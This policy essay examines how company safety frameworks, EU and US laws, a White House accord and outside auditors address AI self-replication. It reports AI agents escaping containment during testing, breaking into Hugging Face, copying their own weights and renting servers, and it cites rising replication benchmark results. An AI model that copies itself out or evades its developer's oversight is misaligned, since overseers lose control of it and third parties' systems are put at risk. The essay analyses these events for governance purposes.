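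Claude 3.7 Sonnet's RepliBench results in 2025 are weak evidence that the old threshold would soon have mattered. RepliBench, like the old threshold, counts one success in ten tries as a pass, but its tasks were different and may have been easier.

The change may have made little difference to protection at first. In May 2025, seven months after removing the replication trigger, Anthropic turned on ASL-3 safeguards for some models because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Those models therefore got the level of protection that the trigger would have required.

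That same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. For weapons, Anthropic worried more about many people getting around a model's safeguards than about a few employees stealing the model. For automated AI research, it worried about models sabotaging the company's work from inside. Neither reason addresses a model that copies out its own weights, although such a model would start with much the same access as an insider.

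### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and gave three main reasons: it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels. None was specific to self-replication.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and one for automated research. It lists no threshold or checkpoint for self-replication. The change log records no such removal after version 3.0, so the checkpoint presumably disappeared in the February rewrite. Version 2.0 had already dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds, and version 3.0 removed what remained, though Air and colleagues attribute the earlier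 change to version 3.0.

### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), three months after Anthropic's. According to Air and colleagues, version 2 moved self-replication from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI requires the danger in a tracked category to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put autonomous replication and adaptation among the areas that could cause severe harm but did not yet meet the conditions. The company said it was working on threat models and tests for those areas.

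Critics disagreed about this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised other parts of the framework but said the research categories seemed good. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that a company can't defend only against dangers it can describe in detail, especially with autonomous replication. That is a fair worry about a system that might find routes its developer hasn't considered. But a company can't act on every danger it can imagine, so it needs some way to choose.

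OpenAI's five conditions are a reasonable way to choose which capabilities to track, if it reapplies them as evidence arrives. Self-replication is easier to measure than it was in April 2025, now that Air and colleagues have tested the whole process in one run. It is more debatable whether replication alone is severe enough, because a replica that only copies itself does little harm beyond wasting electricity.

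### Do the other thresholds cover it?

A company might not need a self-replication threshold if models would reach another threshold first. Anthropic's checkpoint relied partly on this idea, because the same software skills could lead to automated AI research or to self-replication. If a model reached the research threshold first, that threshold's safeguards would already be in place by the time the model could replicate.

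Evidence from 2026 suggests that the order may be the other way round. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's first threshold for automated AI research. Opus 4.6 was the most successful model in Air and colleagues' experiment. Its results show that a model can become good at many of the steps of replication while still below a threshold for AI research, although the targets were easy and the results don't show that it could have spread in the real world.

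A cybersecurity threshold, such as OpenAI's, would cover more of the problem. It should catch most models that can break into well-defended servers, and the safeguards it triggers would also make replication harder. But it could miss agents that rent servers, as BobClaw did.

These changes are hard to defend now mainly because the models' measured ability rose while the companies' obligations weakened. In Air and colleagues' tests, the success rate increased from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in the same month as version 3.0. Nothing suggests that the policy changes caused the improvement, and the companies could not have considered these results, which Air and colleagues published in May 2026. But Anthropic removed the trigger on the grounds that the abilities it had first considered were too weak to matter, and that reason applies less as models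 improve.

### A laboratory that kept the test

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has continued to test for self-replication. Liu and colleagues included it among the seven risks in their first report and among the five they updated in February 2026. The update added the test in which agents had to survive repeated shutdowns, and many agents failed it.

The February report covers 13 models from ten developers, and none is the laboratory's own, so its results are more independent than a company's tests of its own products. But the laboratory can't stop another developer from releasing a model, whatever it finds. Anthropic and OpenAI can withhold their models, but neither the July 2026 policy nor the April 2025 framework specifies a replication result that would require them to.

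### How the commitment lost force

Anthropic's voluntary 2023 rule set a number, a time limit and a budget, but it lasted only 13 months. Vagueness was not the reason it ended. The wording became vaguer afterwards, in version 2.0, which no longer fixed the tests in advance and instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it couldn't show otherwise, so an uncertain result could still lead to action. This worked for biological weapons, where Anthropic says it put the safeguards in place even though it was unsure whether its models had passed the threshold. It never made a similar rule for self-replication, so doubt about a model's ability to replicate had no such effect.

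The checkpoint was weak mainly because it only required a developer to examine the model more closely, which the developer could do while training and selling it as before. Under a threshold with a fixed consequence, the developer would have to accept the consequence or visibly break its promise. OpenAI's research category requires even less than a checkpoint because it sets no level for a model to reach.

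Anthropic could make all these changes because it wrote the policy. Its board approves each new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that can object but cannot veto the text. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, each with a list of changes, so anyone can follow what happened to the replication trigger. It weakened that commitment even though the public record made doing so embarrassing.

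Anthropic's treatment of competitors changed even more. In the 2023 policy, it wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. It could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In a footnote to the 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

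By 2026, the exception had become part of the main design. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if the company is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. It may still pause in other situations. It counts a model as "highly capable" only if the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so neither promise would cover a model that could copy itself across the internet but couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers.

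Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone may leave the lead to developers with weaker protections. It changed the rule in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged had not yet arisen. The argument is reasonable for decisions about release, because customers can go to a competitor, but it is weaker for containment. If a developer's strongest model escapes, the harm doesn't depend much on whether competitors guard theirs. Better protection of the weights also protects the company's most valuable property. A company could still lose the lead by pausing training for a long time, but most of the containment measures discussed earlier don't require that.

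Anthropic also judges its own safeguards. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies already create. An outside review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the published report leaves out important information. At least 200 employees can read the full report, which makes it harder to hide a bad result.

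Self-assessment did reveal some problems. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The second problem is more serious, because such a test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case and may have been right, but outsiders had to rely on its judgement.

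### The case for allowing revisions

A policy that nobody could change would also be a poor safeguard. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy, most language models only answered questions in a chat window, and there was little evidence about which abilities would matter. A company that must keep a threshold it no longer believes in will spend effort on the wrong danger, and its staff may start to treat the whole policy as a formality.

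Detailed rules can also make the tests worse. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods, so it extended the interval to six months. This probably strengthened the policy, even though it looks like a relaxation. The 2026 rewrite may also have avoided a worse outcome. Anthropic says it could have kept its promise to pause but defined the next levels so that it would easily comply, which would have left the promise with little meaning.

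Anthropic acknowledges that its threshold for automated AI research has been difficult to define in practice. It has changed the definition twice since February 2026, first because readers could interpret it in two ways, and then to settle what to do if AI speeds up research while overall progress stays steady or slows. A replication threshold would probably need as many corrections.

But Anthropic kept correcting the AI research threshold and abandoned the one for replication. A company can revise a threshold without losing a safeguard if it keeps the old one in force until a new one replaces it and publishes the test results that led to the change. In 2024, Anthropic could have done this by moving the trigger from early signs of replication in a laboratory to the ability to keep replicating in the real world, which it had described a year earlier.

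## Can law and outside auditors make a checkpoint binding?

A company can weaken a threshold it wrote for itself, as Anthropic did with its replication trigger. It can lobby against a law, but it can't rewrite one alone. But by December 2026, most rules on advanced AI only required companies to publish plans and report accidents. The European Union's AI Act lets officials withdraw a model from the market, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face.

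### What a binding rule would need

Suppose a legislature wanted to turn Anthropic's 2023 trigger into law. The law would have to meet five conditions:

1. It fixes the trigger in advance, for example a success rate on a published type of replication task, so that nobody can move it after seeing a model's score.
2. Someone other than the developer runs the test, or at least chooses the tasks and sees the raw results.
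3. A public authority can order the developer to stop, even in the middle of training.
4. Disobeying costs the developer more than it would gain by going on.
5. The rule applies to everyone who could release such a model.

A fine has to be very large to meet the fourth condition. If a developer expects to gain $1 billion by continuing and sees a one in four chance that the authorities will find out, only a fine above $4 billion would deter it. A direct order to stop needs a smaller penalty, because the authority already knows about the model and only has to check that the developer obeys.

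The trigger's reliability depends on the test, and Uuk and colleagues consider existing tests too unrealistic to be a sound basis for regulation. They also argue against requiring the same standard of evidence for every risk, because loss of control is harder to study than dangers with simpler causes. A law could allow for this by putting the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did for its thresholds.

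### The EU AI Act

Recital 110 of the AI Act lists models that make copies of themselves among the possible "systemic risks" of the most capable models. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duties. The duties are in Article 55, which requires developers of these models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, describes one way to meet these duties. It requires signatories to assess four risks, including loss of control, to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and to hold back any model that exceeds that level. But each developer sets the level itself, so the code alone doesn't set a threshold for replication.

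The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that, as a first step, its AI Office sent developers formal questions in late August about security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

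A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 3% of annual sales is about eleven days of sales, a developer might prefer the fine to a delay of several months.

The bigger problem is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Lawyers contest this reading (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Even if the official is right, the law would apply only after the agents had escaped. If the official is wrong, a research model that the developer never means to sell might stay outside the Act altogether.

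The Commission may soon test its interpretation. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the courts accepted that view, developers would have a strong reason to contain models before release. The Commission says it has only asked for information so far.

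Those requests have already exposed a weakness in relying on developers to report incidents, since they can't report an escape they haven't noticed. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies do report incidents but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

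The Act may also miss small models. It presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters would reach the threshold only after about 62 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four machines in Air and colleagues' experiment, could well fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate an equally capable smaller model, but somebody would have to notice the model first.

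### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can change it as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could still have dropped its replication trigger, but it would have had to comply with the trigger until then.

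SB 53 covers internal use better than the EU's Act does. A developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights and deals with models that get around oversight inside the company. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

A developer might never have to report a replica on someone else's server if it has done no harm. SB 53 counts a model copying out its own weights as a critical incident only if this leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The fine for each violation is at most $1 million, less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that the law's main duties cover.

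New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have come close to a binding release check, although "unreasonable" was open to dispute. The final law follows California's approach instead, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

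Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, private organisations approved by the state would certify developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits. A certifier could withdraw a certificate but couldn't halt a model. Developers would choose their certifier, so a strict one might lose business to a lenient one.

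### Bills for a federal power to stop a model

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down, restrict or shut off a model after a serious incident. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers.

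Parts of this bill suit replication well. One of its triggers is a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, which could happen before any copy leaves the developer's systems. The department could also order a provider to block particular accounts or patterns of use, which would help against API-based replicators. A company could appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

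Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of $20 million a day. A company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue takes in more than that each day, so the fine alone might not persuade the largest developers to comply. The government could also go to court, where continued defiance would be far riskier.

However, the bill does not cover the situation that prompted it. It excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

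The bill's revenue test creates another gap, because it covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the test could exempt a new model until the year after its sales pass that amount, unless the department counted earlier versions as the same technology. The bill lets the department update its definitions, so the department might be able to close this gap without a new law.

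The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government intervene earlier. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government would also license the outside organisations that assess developers, and a company that disobeyed could face criminal penalties. The act would meet more of the five conditions than any law now in force in the US, but its trigger is weak. A model that has copied itself to ten servers without doing any damage may be dangerous, but officials could argue for weeks about whether catastrophe is imminent.

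A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, explicitly mentions self-replication. It would set up a federal testing programme and require officials to report the results to Congress, including any ability to self-replicate, and to submit a plan for permanent oversight.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The kill switch bill was still in committee on 26 November, though Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ended on 3 January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would keep stricter state laws in place and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

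*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the original bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal one. A single federal power to halt a model might be worth losing the state laws. But if Congress removed that power during negotiations and kept the ban on state rules, containment would be weaker than before.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Internal use | Open-weight models | Can it stop a model? |
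| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | Disputed before release | Covered if capable enough | Yes, once the Act applies |
| California SB 53 | In force | Risk summaries to the state | Same duties as hosted models | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House committee | Excludes tests and models not offered to others | Only where the developer also hosts the model | Yes, after an incident |
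| FRONTIER Act | Being rewritten | Power reaches development | Duties fall on whoever trains the model | Yes, if danger is imminent |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Covers training | Signatories' own models | No |

### The White House accord and the courts

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that the accord calls for at each company: controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls should keep models from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways, during training and after release. These controls would cover most escapes, but the accord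 creates no legal duty.

In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Two companies could therefore pass audits that measure different things, and neither audit would have to cover replication.

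The accord may still matter in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A developer without an outside audit looks careless once six large developers have promised to have them.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in and other alleged attacks. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state claims that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. A large award could far exceed the fines in SB 53, and it would put pressure on how developers test models, which several of the statutes don't cover. But courts normally rule years after the harm, and they can't easily help if a replica spreads from an unknown source, because nobody would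 know whom to sue.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An auditor typically checks whether a company follows its rules, while an evaluator tests what its models can do. A replication checkpoint needs both, because a company might follow all its rules and still have a model that can escape.

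To judge containment, evaluators would need access to the finished model, agents' activity during training, records of outgoing connections and a list of every place that holds a copy of the weights. They also need to choose what to examine, but OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to a single week of the July incident.

Auditors' independence depends a lot on who chooses and pays them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Normally, each factory hired its own pollution auditor. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

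AI developers could likewise pay into a central fund that a regulator uses to pay the evaluators it assigns. Assigning them at random would be difficult at first, because few organisations can test frontier models, and many of their staff know people at the companies or have worked there. Even without random assignment, the fund would remove evaluators' fear of losing a client after a bad report.

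Evaluators also need the right to publish what they find. A developer can reasonably ask them to leave out details that would help an attacker, but if the developer also decides which details those are, it can suppress an embarrassing result. A regulator could settle disputes over what to leave out within a fixed time, and the evaluator could publish its overall verdict in the meantime.

The September pledges do not give evaluators a veto, but an inspector without one can still be part of a binding system, as in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at plants. They report to the commission, which can order a plant to close, and the owner must comply. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

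Letting a private evaluator stop training temporarily seems better than giving it a permanent veto, which it might use too often out of caution or never use for fear of a lawsuit. If the evaluator found that a model could copy itself out of its test environment, training would pause for, say, 72 hours while a regulator decided whether to extend the pause. If the evaluator was wrong, the developer would lose three days.

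### Laws that move more slowly than a replica

Most legal deadlines for reporting an incident are too long to contain a fast outbreak. In the earlier example, where replicas doubled every 2.3 days, one replica would become about 90 in the 15 days that the kill switch bill allows. It would become two or three in the 72 hours that New York allows. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days when weights leak, including when a model copies them out itself, and by then there would be four or five replicas. Each deadline runs only from when the company learns of the incident, and in July OpenAI took twelve days to discover one.

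Blycha and colleagues observe that courts answer questions about agents slowly and after the fact, if they answer them at all. A regulator can't approve or refuse each copy in time either. But the law can require the developer to have an automatic stop and let officials test it before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's rule that training pauses if staff can't rule out a serious alert in time would be a good candidate. If a statute contained the same rule, OpenAI could not lengthen the deadline during a busy month. Officials would then spend most of their time on the slower decision of whether the developer may resume.

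### Countries that don't share the rule

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing proposing international red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Because this red line concerns what a system can do, a country could enforce it before any harm occurred.

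Models have arguably crossed that line since. The researchers approved Qwen3.6-27B's chain of copies, but they gave the agent no help once it had started, and nothing suggests that it needed their approval to succeed. An enforceable line would have to specify how well protected the target must be for copying to count. Otherwise governments would have to ban even models that can copy themselves only onto an unprotected test server, including some that anyone can now download.

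China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, also mentions self-replication among the ways humans might lose control of AI. It is guidance, so nobody can be fined for ignoring it. China's binding rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They exempt development that doesn't reach the public, the same stage that the EU exempts.

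One country's rules can apply to some foreign developers. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But the EU has much less power over a developer with no staff, customers or money there. Enforcing the Act against foreign companies also has political consequences. Newsit notes that Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and that formal investigations could worsen the dispute.

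Governments, like companies, fear that holding back a model will let a rival take the lead, so an international rule on release is hard to agree on. A rule on containment should be easier, because a replica that escapes in one country can attack machines in any country, including the one that built it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Brussels is looking at a possible global AI deal after the US elections. A useful first step would be for governments to promise to tell each other within hours when a model escapes.

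Checking that everyone keeps such a promise would be difficult. Other countries can detect an underground nuclear test because it shakes the ground, but a containment failure may leave no sign outside the building. Governments will not let a rival inspect the weights of their best models. They might instead let inspectors check the surroundings, for example whether the computers that hold the weights have any outside connection, which doesn't require seeing the model.

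The kill switch bill would exempt the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. This protects companies from attackers but also keeps the public from learning how often models escape. The bill would at least require the department to explain every emergency order to Congress. Regularly publishing aggregate figures on the number of escapes and the time taken to notice them would also help, because they would inform the public and be of little use to attackers.

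Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so the law has to apply to open-weight models before publication. It also has to cover every developer whose model could replicate itself, in every country, because weights published in one country can be downloaded anywhere.

### Would binding checks help large firms and slow defenders?

Tests, auditors and safety staff cost much the same whether a developer has 50 employees or 5,000. Large firms can afford them and may welcome rules that keep smaller competitors out. Mandatory evaluations could also give a few approved testing organisations a lot of influence over who may sell AI. This is a serious objection, especially when the biggest companies help write the rules.

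Legislators have mostly addressed concerns about competition by exempting smaller developers, as with California's revenue threshold and the kill switch bill's $500 million test. But small companies can train the small models that would be most useful to a replicator, so an exemption based on revenue protects competition but weakens containment.

It would be fairer to apply a cheaper rule to all developers than an expensive one to a few. Every developer using more than a fairly low amount of computing power could run a short screening test, paid for from a public fund. A small company with a harmless model would lose perhaps a few days. A small company whose model can replicate would face the burden of a full evaluation, but with this danger, the company's size makes no difference to the people whose machines get infected.

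Defenders also object, because they need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. An order that switched off a widely used model could disable hospitals' and banks' defences in the middle of an attack, while attackers with an open-weight model would carry on. If regulators took a year to approve each new model, companies might also be defending themselves with weaker tools than the attackers have.

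A halting power can be partial, however. Under the kill switch bill, officials could require a company to disable one capability or move customers to an earlier version of the model, and they would have to consider the effect on critical infrastructure. If they stopped a model during training, defenders could keep using the models already released but would have to wait longer for the next one. That is a real drawback, but a delay of a few weeks seems acceptable if the alternative is releasing a model that defenders would then have to defend against.
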